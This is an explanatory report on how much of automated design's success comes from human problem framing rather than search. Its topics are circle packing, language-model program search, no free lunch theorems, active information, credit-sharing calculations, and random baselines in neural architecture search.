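# How much of automated design's success comes from human problem framing

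## The parts of an automated design problem and who supplies them

Automated design uses computer procedures to find designs that score well on a problem somebody has set up. The designs may be antennas, brackets, circuits, neural networks, molecules or algorithms. The idea goes back at least to 1963, when Kamentsky and Liu described in IBM's research journal a program that searched for logic circuits able to recognize printed characters. Hardware limits restricted which circuits were acceptable, and the program scored each circuit by how well it told sample characters apart.

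The *framing* of an automated design problem is everything fixed before the search starts, including the goal, the rules, the range of allowed designs, the test, the starting design and any hints. The *search* is the procedure that, given a framing, proposes candidate designs and keeps the better ones. When a design found in this way beats what people had before, both the framing and the search have contributed, and it is not obvious how much each contributed.

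### Twenty-six circles in a square

A small geometry puzzle has all the parts of an automated design problem. The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size and may touch, but they must not overlap or stick out of the square.

A person can get fairly close to the best known packing by hand. Twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 fit in a five-by-five grid, so their radii sum to 2.5, and one more circle of radius 0.0414 fits in the gap between four neighbours, which brings the total to 2.541. The best known packing has no symmetry and reaches 2.636, less than 4 percent more. Nobody knows whether it is optimal. The circles cannot cover more area than the square has, which limits the sum to √(26/π), about 2.877. Agarwal (2026) lowered this limit to 2.717 in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six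 Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, so the best known sum can be improved by at most about 3 percent.

Before a computer can work on this puzzle, somebody has to choose how to describe a design. The usual description of a packing lists two coordinates and a radius for each of the 26 circles, or 78 numbers in all. The *search space* is the set of designs that the chosen description can express, and no search can find a design outside it.

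A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable design must meet, whatever its score. Circle i, with centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, lies inside the square if rᵢ is no larger than xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ, yᵢ or 1 − yᵢ. That makes 104 inequalities for 26 circles. Two circles i and j do not overlap if

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

There are 325 pairs, hence 429 inequalities in all.

The *objective* is the quantity that the search must maximize or minimize, here r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆. In the puzzle, this sum is exactly what people want, but engineering objectives seldom match the real aim so well. A firm wants a bracket that lasts for years and costs little to make, whereas a computer can easily calculate the bracket's stiffness at a given weight. A *proxy* is a computable objective that stands in for the real aim. A *specification error* is a mismatch between what people wanted and what the framing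 rewards or allows.

The *evaluator* is the simulator, test or program that computes a candidate's score. For an antenna it may be a demanding physics simulation; for the circles a few lines of code are enough. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reprints the checker that came with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs. This checker rejects a packing if the centres of any two circles are closer than the sum of their radii, then checks that every circle lies within the walls, all in ordinary rounded computer arithmetic. Agarwal's checker treats every coordinate as an exact fraction and tests all 429 inequalities without rounding. A packing with a minute overlap could therefore pass the rounded test and fail the exact one, even though the mathematical problem is the same.

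### How the main families of search work

Once these pieces are in place, the machine proposes 78 numbers, runs the evaluator, keeps or discards the result, and repeats. Families of search methods differ mainly in how they generate the next candidate.

*Random search* draws candidates independently at random from the search space and keeps the best. It does badly on the 78-number description because, among 26 circles of random size and position, some pair nearly always overlaps. It is still useful as a *baseline*, the simpler method or set-up against which researchers measure a gain. If random search does nearly as well as an elaborate procedure in the same search space, the elaborate procedure did not contribute much.

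*Evolutionary algorithms* are loosely modelled on natural selection. They start with a population of candidates, score them all and pick mostly the better ones as parents. New candidates come from making small random changes to one parent (mutation) or mixing two (recombination). The evaluator scores these too, and low scorers are dropped. For the circles, a mutation might shift one centre slightly, and a recombination might join the left half of one packing to the right half of another. These algorithms need only scores, so they can be used even when nobody can calculate the objective's slope. Somebody still has to choose the encoding and the kinds of mutation, and decide whether a packing with one slight overlap is worthless or only loses points.

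*Gradient-based optimization* calculates how the score would change if each of the 78 numbers moved slightly, then moves all of them in the direction of fastest improvement. Maximizing the score alone would just inflate every circle, so people usually subtract a penalty for each overlap, such as a multiple of (rᵢ + rⱼ − dᵢⱼ)², where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two centres. The circles then grow until they press against one another and the walls. The method is fast even with very many numbers, and topology optimization, a standard way of computing the shapes of load-bearing parts, relies on it. But it stops at a packing that no small change improves, and which one it reaches depends on the starting layout.

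*Program search* with a language model, or code evolution, looks for programs that produce packings. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the loop in *AlphaEvolve*. The system draws an earlier program from a database and puts it into a prompt with a few others as inspiration, along with their scores. A language model returns an edit. The evaluator runs the edited program, and the system stores it with its score in the database. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly let the system evolve search procedures, because calling a language model is much slower than checking a packing. Each procedure has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to try to improve on the best construction so far, so one call to the model can lead to millions of fast trials.

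One family of methods can therefore contain another. *EvoAlloc* (2026) includes part of an evolved circle-packing program that starts from five different layouts and moves the centres by annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse score, though less often over time. The program then takes gradient steps and finally calculates the best radii. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which presents another program-search system, reports a discovered program with much the same sequence. Program search can itself be random. One method that Gideoni and colleagues test requests many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best.

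### One puzzle, several framings

*ExpEvolve* (2026) describes an alternative to the 78 numbers, in which the evolved program proposes only the 26 centres. Once the centres are in place, every distance dᵢⱼ is known, so the conditions on the radii become linear: rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ dᵢⱼ for each pair, and rᵢ no larger than the distance to the nearest wall. Linear programming, a standard technique for such problems, then finds the best radii exactly.

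The search now chooses 52 numbers, the coordinates of the 26 centres. Any 26 points in the square give a packing without overlaps, though a circle may occasionally have radius zero, so even random search produces a valid packing on every draw. The best packing is still reachable, because its centres are still in the search space and the linear program computes their radii. This is a *reformulation*, a change to the objective, constraints or search space that keeps the underlying aim the same.

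Hints in the prompt are also part of the framing. Gideoni and colleagues use a minimal prompt with the task, the checker and a time limit. They also reprint the default prompt of the ShinkaEvolve system, which contains the best known sum of the radii, a warning that a purely hexagonal arrangement may not be optimal, a suggestion to put larger circles near the centre, and the names of library routines for optimizing the radii. The prompt in *CodeEvolve* (2025) includes the exact score to beat and advice to prefer starting layouts that are sure to be valid. All three prompts could be described as "packing 26 circles", but the wording alone can change how reliably a system reaches its best score.

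The same kind of component can also come from either the framing or the search. In the 52-number variant, people supplied the linear program beforehand, so it is part of the framing. The evolved program in *EvoAlloc* also calls a linear program, which came from the search if nobody had put it in the starting code.

### Where people intervene

Novikov and colleagues helped work out how to solve their problems, although in their diagram the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". They chose for each problem whether to evolve a construction or a procedure for finding one, and for some sizes of matrix multiplication they put their own ideas into the starting program and got better results. People can step in at seven points, roughly in this order.

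1. Choosing the problem. Georgiev and colleagues took 67 problems from the mathematical literature, most of which they could restate as bounds on a number. Novikov and colleagues leave out tasks that need manual experiments. A success rate on such a list partly reflects the choice of list.
2. Describing the designs. Under Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, the user marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and the rest stays fixed. The guide warns against a space so narrow that an ordinary grid search could cover it.
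3. Writing the objective. For a puzzle about cylinders that must all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching cylinders. They scored the distances between cylinders instead, which gives credit for near misses, and the search went faster and further.
4. Building the evaluator. This takes minutes for circles. It is harder when, say, a function must be positive everywhere and a program can test it only at a finite number of points, since a candidate can then score well by misbehaving in between.
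5. Seeding the search with a starting design or a hint. In a problem from finite geometry, the search for small "Nikodym sets", AlphaEvolve at first missed the best known size. Georgiev and colleagues then added to the prompt that a set of that size was possible, without a method for building it, and the system found several.
6. Rerunning after a bad result. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. A typical user started with short runs, looked at what came out, revised the set-up and only then paid for a run of several days. Some revisions closed loopholes: one program had earned its score by redefining what the length of a list meant.
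7. Picking the winner. For the circles the highest valid sum wins. The mathematicians had to judge whether a high score came from a new strategy or a lucky configuration, and which results deserved a closer look.

Rerunning a search with a changed set-up counts as a new framing and a new search. After the search, people choose the final design from the results. This step is separate from both framing and search, and an account of a success that omits it overstates the machine's share.

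Language models can also do some of the framing. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built, one model drafts the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator from a short description, and another checks the draft for known loopholes. The drafts were sometimes wrong at first, and the mathematicians corrected them. Even so, a growing part of the set-up may come from machines, so evidence that framing matters doesn't necessarily show that human input matters.

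### Three meanings of "how much"

The question of how much success comes from framing can mean how many hours people spend on the set-up, and the answer depends on which hours are counted. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. Bäuerle and colleagues report that in-house experts spent many months learning which formulations suited the system. The shorter time depends partly on those months of learning, because a team that already knows which formulations work can set up its next problem quickly.

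The question can also be how much a better framing improves the result when the search stays the same, compared with how much a better search improves it under the old framing. Answering this requires a controlled experiment. Gideoni and colleagues ran one on an inequality from Fourier analysis, and reformulating the problem improved the result more than any of their search methods had under the original framing. The size of such a gain depends on the baseline, since a clumsy original framing leaves a lot of room for improvement.

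Or the question may be whether success was possible at all without the framing. Suppose the person who sets up the circle problem limits every radius to 0.1. Twenty-six circles then add up to 2.6 at most, and no search of any kind can reach 2.636. Gideoni and colleagues tried this limit, and all three of their methods ended at the same lower score. (They print it as 2.514. The hand-made grid obeys the limit and scores 2.541, so two digits may have changed places.)

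The same piece of framing can matter a lot by one measure and little by another. Typing the limit on the radius takes a few seconds, so it wouldn't show up in a study of working hours, but it determines whether the record can be reached. A good evaluator may take weeks to build and be indispensable, but a comparison between two teams that share it will show no gain from it. Studies of engineers at work mostly measure effort, and controlled experiments mostly measure gain. There is less evidence about what a framing makes possible. It comes from proofs that a framing excludes the desired design and, less conclusively, from cases like the Nikodym sets, where a search failed under one framing and succeeded under another.

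## What theory says about dividing credit between framing and search

How much a search adds depends on the problem people give it. The best-known mathematical result on this dependence is the no free lunch theorem, from Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Under its assumptions, no search method beats random search on average over all problems, so a method that does beat it must suit the problem at hand.

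### The no free lunch theorem on three designs

The theorem concerns a finite set X of designs and a finite set Y of possible scores. Digital computers meet both conditions automatically, because they store every number in a fixed number of bits. An objective function gives each design a score, so there are |Y| to the power |X| possible functions. A search method is a rule that takes the designs tried so far, with their scores, and returns a design not yet tried. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct tries and judge a method only by the scores it turns up, which leaves out running time. They proved that for any two methods A and B, and any sequence of scores y₁, …, yₘ,

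Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, A) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, B),

where both sums run over all functions f. Averaged over every possible objective function, all methods have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. They therefore do equally well by any measure that depends on the scores alone.

With three designs (a, b and c) and two scores (1 if the design works, 0 if it fails), there are eight possible functions from designs to scores. Method L tries a, b and c in that order. Method M tries b first, then a if b works or c if b fails, and then the remaining design.

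| Scores of a, b, c | Sequence under L | Sequence under M |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Each method produces each of the eight sequences exactly once. Each finds a working design within two tries for six of the eight functions. L fails when only c works, M fails when only a works, and both fail when no design works.

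Häggström (2007) gives a short proof in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*. Drawing one of the eight functions at random is equivalent to tossing a separate fair coin for each design. The results already seen give no information about the others, so any untested design a method picks next has a probability of one half of working. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

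Now suppose that a, b and c are brackets of increasing thickness, and that a bracket always holds if a thinner one does. Only four functions remain: none hold, only c holds, b and c hold, or all three hold. If these are equally likely, trying c first succeeds three times out of four, and trying a first succeeds one time out of four. A random first choice succeeds half the time.

An engineer who knows the rule about thickness but still starts with *a* therefore does worse than random search. Wolpert and Macready make the same point more generally, arguing that structure in a problem is no reason to prefer a method unless somebody knows the structure and chooses the method accordingly. In their geometric version, one list of numbers gives the probability of each objective function, and another gives the method's chance of success on each. The method's overall chance of success is found by multiplying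 the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and it is high when the two lists are "aligned".

### Why general methods still work

The no free lunch theorems don't imply that every method needs tailoring to every problem. Wolpert and Macready accept that real objective functions are not drawn uniformly. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the exact conditions under which a no free lunch result holds when some functions are more likely than others, and concludes that we cannot expect real problems to meet them. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, except in a few extreme cases, no such theorem holds for functions whose inputs are real numbers, such as the coordinates of a circle.

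Real problems usually have a property Häggström calls clustering, meaning that similar designs tend to have similar scores. Making a bracket a tenth of a millimetre thicker, for example, barely changes its stiffness. If scores were drawn uniformly at random, the thicker bracket's score would be no more likely to resemble the original's than any other design's. Hill climbing, which tries small changes to the current design and keeps the improvements, works because of clustering. It can beat random search on problems from many fields without using any knowledge specific to those fields.

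But people usually decide which designs count as neighbours, and Häggström notes that they have much freedom in this choice. Two bit strings may be neighbours if they differ in one bit, and two orderings of a list if swapping two items turns one into the other. The same hill climber can do well with one choice and get stuck with another, so its success depends on how the designs are described as well as on the method.

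Writing the objective can require even more human knowledge. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, asks what objective would lead an evolutionary algorithm from assorted materials to an optical camera. An objective that only tests whether the finished object takes pictures gives no guidance at the start. A useful objective must reward the intermediate steps in the right order, so whoever writes it must know roughly what a camera looks like and how to make one. Toffoli holds that writing the objective should take much less knowledge than designing the object directly, and he argues that ambitious applications tend not to meet this standard.

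This argument rests on an imagined case and doesn't hold everywhere. For example, the checker for the 26 circles is a few lines long and contains nothing about what a good packing looks like. The argument is stronger where partial success is hard to score, as with half a camera.

### Active information

The no free lunch theorem gives no number for a single successful search. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, proposed one. Let p be the chance that a blind search finds an acceptable design, and q the chance that the actual search does. Their measure, active information, is

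log₂(q/p) = (−log₂ p) − (−log₂ q).

The term −log₂ p measures the problem's difficulty under blind search, and −log₂ q measures the difficulty that remains. Each bit of active information doubles the chance of success.

Suppose one design among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, is acceptable. A single blind query finds it with probability 1/2²⁰, so the difficulty is 20 bits. If the actual search succeeds half the time, 1 bit of difficulty remains, and the active information is the other 19 bits.

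Dembski and Marks use the example of a combination lock with five wheels of ten digits each. Eight different guesses have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. Knowing that all five digits are even leaves only 3,125 combinations and raises the chance to 8 in 3,125. The hint makes success 32 times as likely, and their measure, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is 5 bits. In this report's terms, the hint is pure framing because it shrinks the search space but the search is still blind. A false hint lowers the chance of success and makes the measure negative.

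The measure comes from the debate over intelligent design, the claim that complex living things must be the work of an intelligent agent because natural laws alone cannot produce them. Dembski, one of its best-known proponents, used the no free lunch theorem to argue against Darwinian evolution in a 2002 book. He announced the 2009 paper on his blog under the title *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*.

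The paper, which is about computer search, concludes that nobody should describe evolutionary algorithms as creators of new information. It asks researchers to report both the difficulty of their problem and the information they put in. Dembski and Marks write in *The Search for a Search* (2010) that this information typically comes from programmers who know the problem. Their *Evolutionary Informatics* slides apply the idea to engineering, using the example of an antenna that NASA designed by evolutionary search. The slides list two human steps before the search: building a model with adjustable parameters and choosing a measure of fitness.

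The formula's origin doesn't determine whether it is useful for engineering. A ratio of two success rates is ordinary arithmetic, and reporting a problem's difficulty is good practice, since an elaborate algorithm may have succeeded only because the problem was easy. Random search can work surprisingly well. Tom English, a computer scientist and critic of Dembski and Marks, calculated in 1999 that 916 random tries are 99.99 percent certain to find a design better than 99 percent of all designs, however many there are. The blog The Panda's Thumb reprinted the passage in *Intelligent Design explained* (2006). But if only one design among 2²⁰ is acceptable, even a 50 percent chance of finding it takes 524,288 different tries.

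### Is blind search a neutral starting point?

The value of p depends on treating all designs in the space as equally likely. In a 2007 paper criticizing Dembski's book, Häggström objects that treating possibilities as equally likely is an assumption about the world like any other, and his objection applies equally to p.

A later book review, Häggström's *How objective is objective Bayesianism*, illustrates this with a picture of a million by a million pixels, each black or white. If all such pictures are equally likely, the picture will almost certainly look uniformly grey. Someone who held this assumption and saw that three quarters of the picture were solid black would still be certain that the last quarter was grey. Häggström also shows that the answer depends on the vocabulary. Spreading belief evenly over "ill" and "healthy" gives one probability of illness, and splitting "healthy"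 into "susceptible" and "immune" gives another, although the patient hasn't changed.

The same problem arises in the circle puzzle. Blind draws almost always fail under the 78-number description but always give a valid packing under the 52-number one with its linear program. If the target is any valid packing whose radii sum to at least 2.5, p is far higher under the shorter description, so the same successful search gets fewer bits. The linear program gets part of the credit when we measure from the longer description but none when we measure from the shorter one, because the blind search then uses it too.

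Dembski and Marks have two replies. The first is that their measure, like decibels, is always relative to some reference level, and that "Other baselines can be used". In the 2010 paper they define it for any reference distribution. The second reply defends the uniform distribution by appealing to Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, under which somebody with no prior knowledge must treat all outcomes as equally probable. The abstract of a second paper from 2009, which Dembski posted in *New Dembski-Marks Paper*, adds that, over all possible translations of one search space into another, a translation is as likely to lower the chance of success as to raise it.

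In the comments under that post, the probability theorist Peter Olofsson replied with the example of a deck of cards. We can assume a uniform distribution for a well-shuffled deck because we know that somebody shuffled it, but we have no such reason to assume one for a deck of unknown history, which may be new and perfectly ordered. English made a related point in *Work is not information* (2009), arguing that the blind search already benefits from whoever set the boundaries of the search space, for instance by fixing the length of a DNA sequence in advance.

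The defence by averaging doesn't help an engineer much either, because a team works with one description of its designs, not an average over all possible ones. The comparison with decibels is sound, but accepting it means conceding that the number of bits depends on both the search and the reference, and the reference needs its own justification.

The same difficulty arises in choosing a search method. Dembski and Marks argue that a programmer who lacks knowledge of the problem would have to search for a good search, and they prove that this becomes exponentially harder as the required active information grows. They measure the difficulty by a blind draw from all possible searches. In practice, people start with methods that worked on earlier problems, and clustering gives those methods a good chance on the next one.

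### The same bits from different sources

Even if everyone agreed on p, active information would not divide the credit between framing and search. Dembski and Marks calculate that Q blind queries carry about log₂ Q bits more than one, so 1,024 random guesses are worth about 10 bits. English objects that the guesser has only done more work and knows no more about the problem than before.

The 19 bits from the example above can therefore come entirely from framing or entirely from computing effort. In the first case, an engineer narrows the 2²⁰ designs down to two, one of them acceptable, and the computer picks one at random. In the second, the engineer does nothing and the computer blindly tries 524,288 different designs. Both approaches succeed half the time, which is a gain of 19 bits over a single blind query.

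Credit is even harder to divide when framing and search work together. Suppose each of the 2²⁰ designs is a string of 20 bits, only one string is acceptable, and a search gets 21 tries. One objective only distinguishes the acceptable string from the rest, while a richer one counts how many of a string's bits are right. One search is blind, and the other starts from any string, flips the bits one at a time and keeps each flip that raises the score. The table gives the chance of success for each combination when every string is equally likely to be the acceptable one.

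| | Blind search | Bit-flipping search |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail objective | about 1 in 50,000 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| Objective that counts correct bits | about 1 in 50,000 | certain |

The 21 tries alone account for 4.4 bits. The other 15.6 bits require both the richer objective and the bit-flipping search, because the blind search doesn't use the hints in the score and the pass-or-fail objective provides none for bit-flipping to use.

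For similar searches, Dembski and Marks credit the knowledge in the objective, which they compare to the children's game in which players call out "warmer" and "colder". One could equally credit the search, since the calls help only a player who acts on them. In each example, they identify the source of the bits by reading the algorithm, then assign the number of bits to that source.

### A worked example of sharing the credit

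Suppose a team wants to make a metal part lighter, and it tries all four combinations of a poor or good framing with a weak or strong search. The table gives invented figures for the mass saved compared with the old part.

| | Weak search | Strong search |
|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 10% | 15% |
| Good framing | 40% | 60% |

The saving is 10 percent with the worst combination of framing and search and 60 percent with the best, a gain of 50 percentage points. If the team improves the framing first, the saving rises to 40 percent, and the stronger search then lifts it to 60, so framing gets 30 points of the credit and search gets 20. If the team improves the search first, the saving rises to 15 percent, and the better framing then lifts it to 60, so search gets 5 points and framing gets 45.

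Neither order is the correct one, so one option is to average the two results. Framing then gets 37.5 of the 50 points, or 75 percent, and search gets 12.5 points, or 25 percent. Game theorists use the same rule, known as the Shapley value, to divide a joint profit among partners. Together, the two improvements gain 15 points more than the sum of their separate gains, and the rule splits these 15 points equally. The equal split is a convention, and no measurement could show that half of the joint gain came from framing.

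The share also changes with the starting point. If the starting point is no search instead of the weak search, the part keeps its old mass, so the saving there is zero under either framing.

| | No search | Strong search |
|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 0% | 15% |
| Good framing | 0% | 60% |

If the framing improves first, it gets no points and search gets all 60. If search improves first, it gets 15 points and framing gets 45. On average, framing gets 22.5 of the 60 points, or 37.5 percent. Framing's share has halved, even though the best design, the good framing and the strong search are the same as before.

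The opposite change favours framing. Without any objective a computer has nothing to search for, so suppose that "no framing" saves nothing, whatever the search. Framing then gets 83 percent of the credit if the baseline is no framing and a weak search, while framing and search get 50 percent each if the baseline is no framing and no search. The scale matters a little too. If the team uses the logarithm of the remaining mass, as active information uses the logarithm of a probability, framing's share in the original example falls from 75 to about 71 percent.

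The share of a success that comes from framing can be defined only relative to a stated poorer framing and a stated weaker search. A claim such as "the computer did 80 percent of the work" is incomplete without these two baselines, and so is the ratio of artificial to human intelligence that the computer scientist John Koza used to judge automated designs.

### An experiment that would measure a share

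Once a team has stated its baselines, it can measure the share by testing every framing with every search. Many studies test only some of these combinations. In the example above, a study that improved only the search would find a gain of 5 points under the poor framing and 20 under the good one. For the Fourier inequality, Gideoni and colleagues compared a better framing with better searches under the old framing. In the example, this would compare a gain of 30 points with a gain of 5. That comparison shows which improvement to make first, but it leaves out the extra 15 points from making both.

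The four combinations also need a common final test. Two framings may have different objectives, which makes their scores hard to compare, so the team should weigh and load-test all the finished parts in the same way. This also reveals cases where a stronger search makes the part worse by exploiting an error in the objective that a weak search would not have found.

Each combination of framing and search should get the same number of evaluations, or the same budget of money and time if some searches use more of either per try. Otherwise extra work will look like a better method, which was English's complaint about counting bits. Each combination also needs several runs because most searches involve chance.

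Random search is a natural choice for the weak search. Wolpert and Macready show that for a given problem and number of tries, random search's chance of reaching a certain score equals the fraction of all possible search methods that reach it. If random search would usually match a method's result, so would most methods.

A poor framing is harder to choose fairly, since it should not be clumsy on purpose. One solution is to use the framing that a competent engineer writes on the first day, before seeing any results. The good framing needs similar care, because if the person who wrote it repaired the constraints after watching the strong search fail, it now includes some of what the search found, and the experiment will wrongly credit that to the framing.

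Finally, the experiment has to cover a range of problems chosen in advance. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalizing from a few test problems, because a method that suits those may do worse than random search on others. The same caution applies to framing. The 75 percent figure is specific to one bracket and the two baselines, and another part could give a very different result.

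## Experiments in neural architecture search: what random choice achieves

Neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks, suits this kind of experiment. People define a set of possible networks and a way of training them, and an algorithm picks a network. Anyone with the code can replace the algorithm with random choice and leave everything else unchanged. Several groups did this from 2019 onwards, and the algorithms compared less well with random choice than most people in the field had expected.

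### What people fix and what the algorithm picks

A neural network passes data through a series of operations containing adjustable numbers, called weights, which the network learns during training. Its architecture consists of the operations and the connections between them. In image networks, the usual operations are convolutions, which slide a small filter over the image, and pooling, which shrinks the image by keeping the largest or average value in each patch.

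In the most popular search spaces, the algorithm designs only one or two small blocks, called cells, and researchers stack copies of them in a fixed skeleton. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) explains that they do this because the best hand-made image networks repeat the same block many times. In the space that came with DARTS, a well-known method, a cell has eight connections with eight possible operations each, and the space holds about 10¹⁸ networks.

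People choose the list of operations, the skeleton, the number of cells and the training recipe, including how long to train and how to vary the training images. All of this is framing, and much of it reuses what people had already discovered. The NASBench-101 search space, for instance, draws on ResNet and Inception, two successful hand-designed networks.

The evaluator trains a candidate and measures its accuracy on images held back from training. Doing this in full for thousands of candidates took the early methods thousands of GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Many later methods use weight sharing instead. They train one large network that contains all the candidates, then score each candidate with weights taken from that network. This score is a proxy for the accuracy the candidate would reach if trained alone.

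### Random sampling and random search

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes two random baselines. Random sampling returns a single randomly drawn network, so its expected result is the average performance across the search space. Random search returns the best of k draws, which is expected to rank in roughly the top 100/k percent of the space.

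A method that beats random sampling may do so only because it tried many networks. To beat random search with the same amount of compute, it must choose better which networks to try next. Lindauer and Hutter recommend comparing against both, because without these comparisons a good result may come from the search space or the training recipe.

Early comparisons barely tested random search. The paper introducing ENAS, a leading method that combined weight sharing with reinforcement learning, compared it with only one random network. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS. They also stopped training weaker networks early. Every random network trained for one pass through the data, the best quarter went on to train four times as long, and so on up to 300 passes. This allowed them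 to test more than 300 networks on one benchmark and more than 700 on the other.

The first benchmark, Penn Treebank, tests how well a network predicts the next word of a text. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. The second benchmark, CIFAR-10, is a collection of small images in ten classes.

| Method | Penn Treebank, perplexity | CIFAR-10, mean error | CIFAR-10, best run |
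|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% | 2.85% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | not reported | 2.89% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% | 2.62% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% | 2.71% |

Li and Talwalkar conclude that random search with early stopping does at least as well as ENAS. On CIFAR-10 they compared only the best runs, since ENAS had no published mean. On Penn Treebank they could not reproduce ENAS's published perplexity of 56.3 (lower is better), and its network scored 58.6 when trained with the DARTS code. DARTS beat random search with early stopping on both benchmarks. Random search with weight sharing beat DARTS on Penn Treebank, but a second run with different random seeds scored 56.5, one point worse, which is a larger gap than most of those between methods. A network designed by hand scored 54.4, better than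 any of them.

### One random network against a full search

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used the weaker baseline, random sampling. They ran each search method ten times, drew ten random networks from the same space and trained all the resulting networks in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the random networks averaged 96.48 percent accuracy, compared with 96.62 for DARTS, 96.76 for ENAS, 96.86 for NAO and 95.99 for BayesNAS. On Penn Treebank, only ENAS did better than the random networks, by a margin well within chance.

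The paper's verdict that the search policies are "no better than random" is a little too harsh. ENAS and NAO beat randomly chosen networks on CIFAR-10 by less than half a percentage point, but the paper's own significance tests make chance an unlikely explanation. Still, that is a small gain for a full architecture search.

Either few networks in the space were much better than average, or the methods failed to find the ones that were. To find out which, Yu and colleagues turned to smaller spaces in which the quality of every network was known. None of the methods found the best network in a space of only 32, where training each network ten times took about 5,000 GPU-hours in total.

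They traced much of the failure to weight sharing. In the 32-network space, the ranking by shared weights had no correlation with the true ranking (−0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1). In NASBench-101, which holds 423,624 image networks, the correlation was 0.195. With true accuracies instead, ENAS's probability of beating random choice rose from 0.07 to 0.90, and NAO's rose from 0.62 to 0.92.

So the search procedures worked once they had a usable score. The fault was in the evaluator, which this report defines as part of the framing. However, White and colleagues point out that weight-sharing methods combine search and evaluation so closely that the two can't be separated in the usual way.

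### The training recipe and the hand-made space

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each method they trained eight random networks from its own space with its own recipe, then ran the search eight times and trained the winners identically. They report the relative improvement,

RI = 100 × (accuracy of the searched networks − accuracy of the random ones) / accuracy of the random ones.

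The 40 results range from −3.44 to 2.87 percent. Thirteen are negative, so in about a third of cases the search returned networks worse than the average network in its search space. Only one method, PDARTS, improved on random sampling for all five datasets. The methods' settings came from work on CIFAR-10, and most of the failures are on other datasets.

Yang and colleagues then trained the same eight random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 with increasingly elaborate training recipes. The simplest used 600 passes through the data and no extra techniques. The most elaborate used 1,500 passes, blanked out patches of the training images, applied other automatic distortions and widened the network. It improved accuracy by over 3 percentage points compared with the simplest, whereas the best gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. The best of the eight networks reached 98.15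 percent accuracy, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

The recipe's 3-point effect is measured against a baseline with every trick switched off, which is simpler than the recipe DARTS used. Widening the network also changes the architecture, though people made that change. But even a recipe effect half as large would exceed any of the gains from search.

The DARTS search space left little room to improve on random choice. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from it, and their accuracy ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 percent, with an average of 97.03. Retraining the same network with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39, so part of the best network's lead was probably luck.

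Yang and colleagues replaced the available operations with deliberately inefficient ones, including convolutions with 11-by-11 filters, and accuracies fell by only 0.18 points. The number of cells, which people set by hand, affected accuracy much more. They think it very likely that the search space succeeds because of its well-engineered cell structure.

These differences are larger in practice than they look when expressed as accuracy. The average network in the DARTS space misclassifies 2.97 percent of images and the best misclassifies 2.44 percent, which is 18 percent fewer mistakes. A perfect search would therefore be useful, but the methods available in 2019 captured only part of that gain, and a better training recipe was an easier way to reduce errors further.

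### Where the search makes a difference

NASBench-101 allows a fairer test of search, because its creators trained every network in it three times and published the results. A researcher can then simulate a search by looking up scores. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Wen, Liu and colleagues gave several methods the same number of networks to try. After 2,000 networks, random search averaged 93.66 percent test accuracy and regularized evolution, an evolutionary algorithm that discards the oldest candidates, averaged 93.97. Choosing the network with the best validation score in the entire space gives 94.18 on average. (The network that is truly best on the test images scores 94.32, but no search can identify it from validation scores.)

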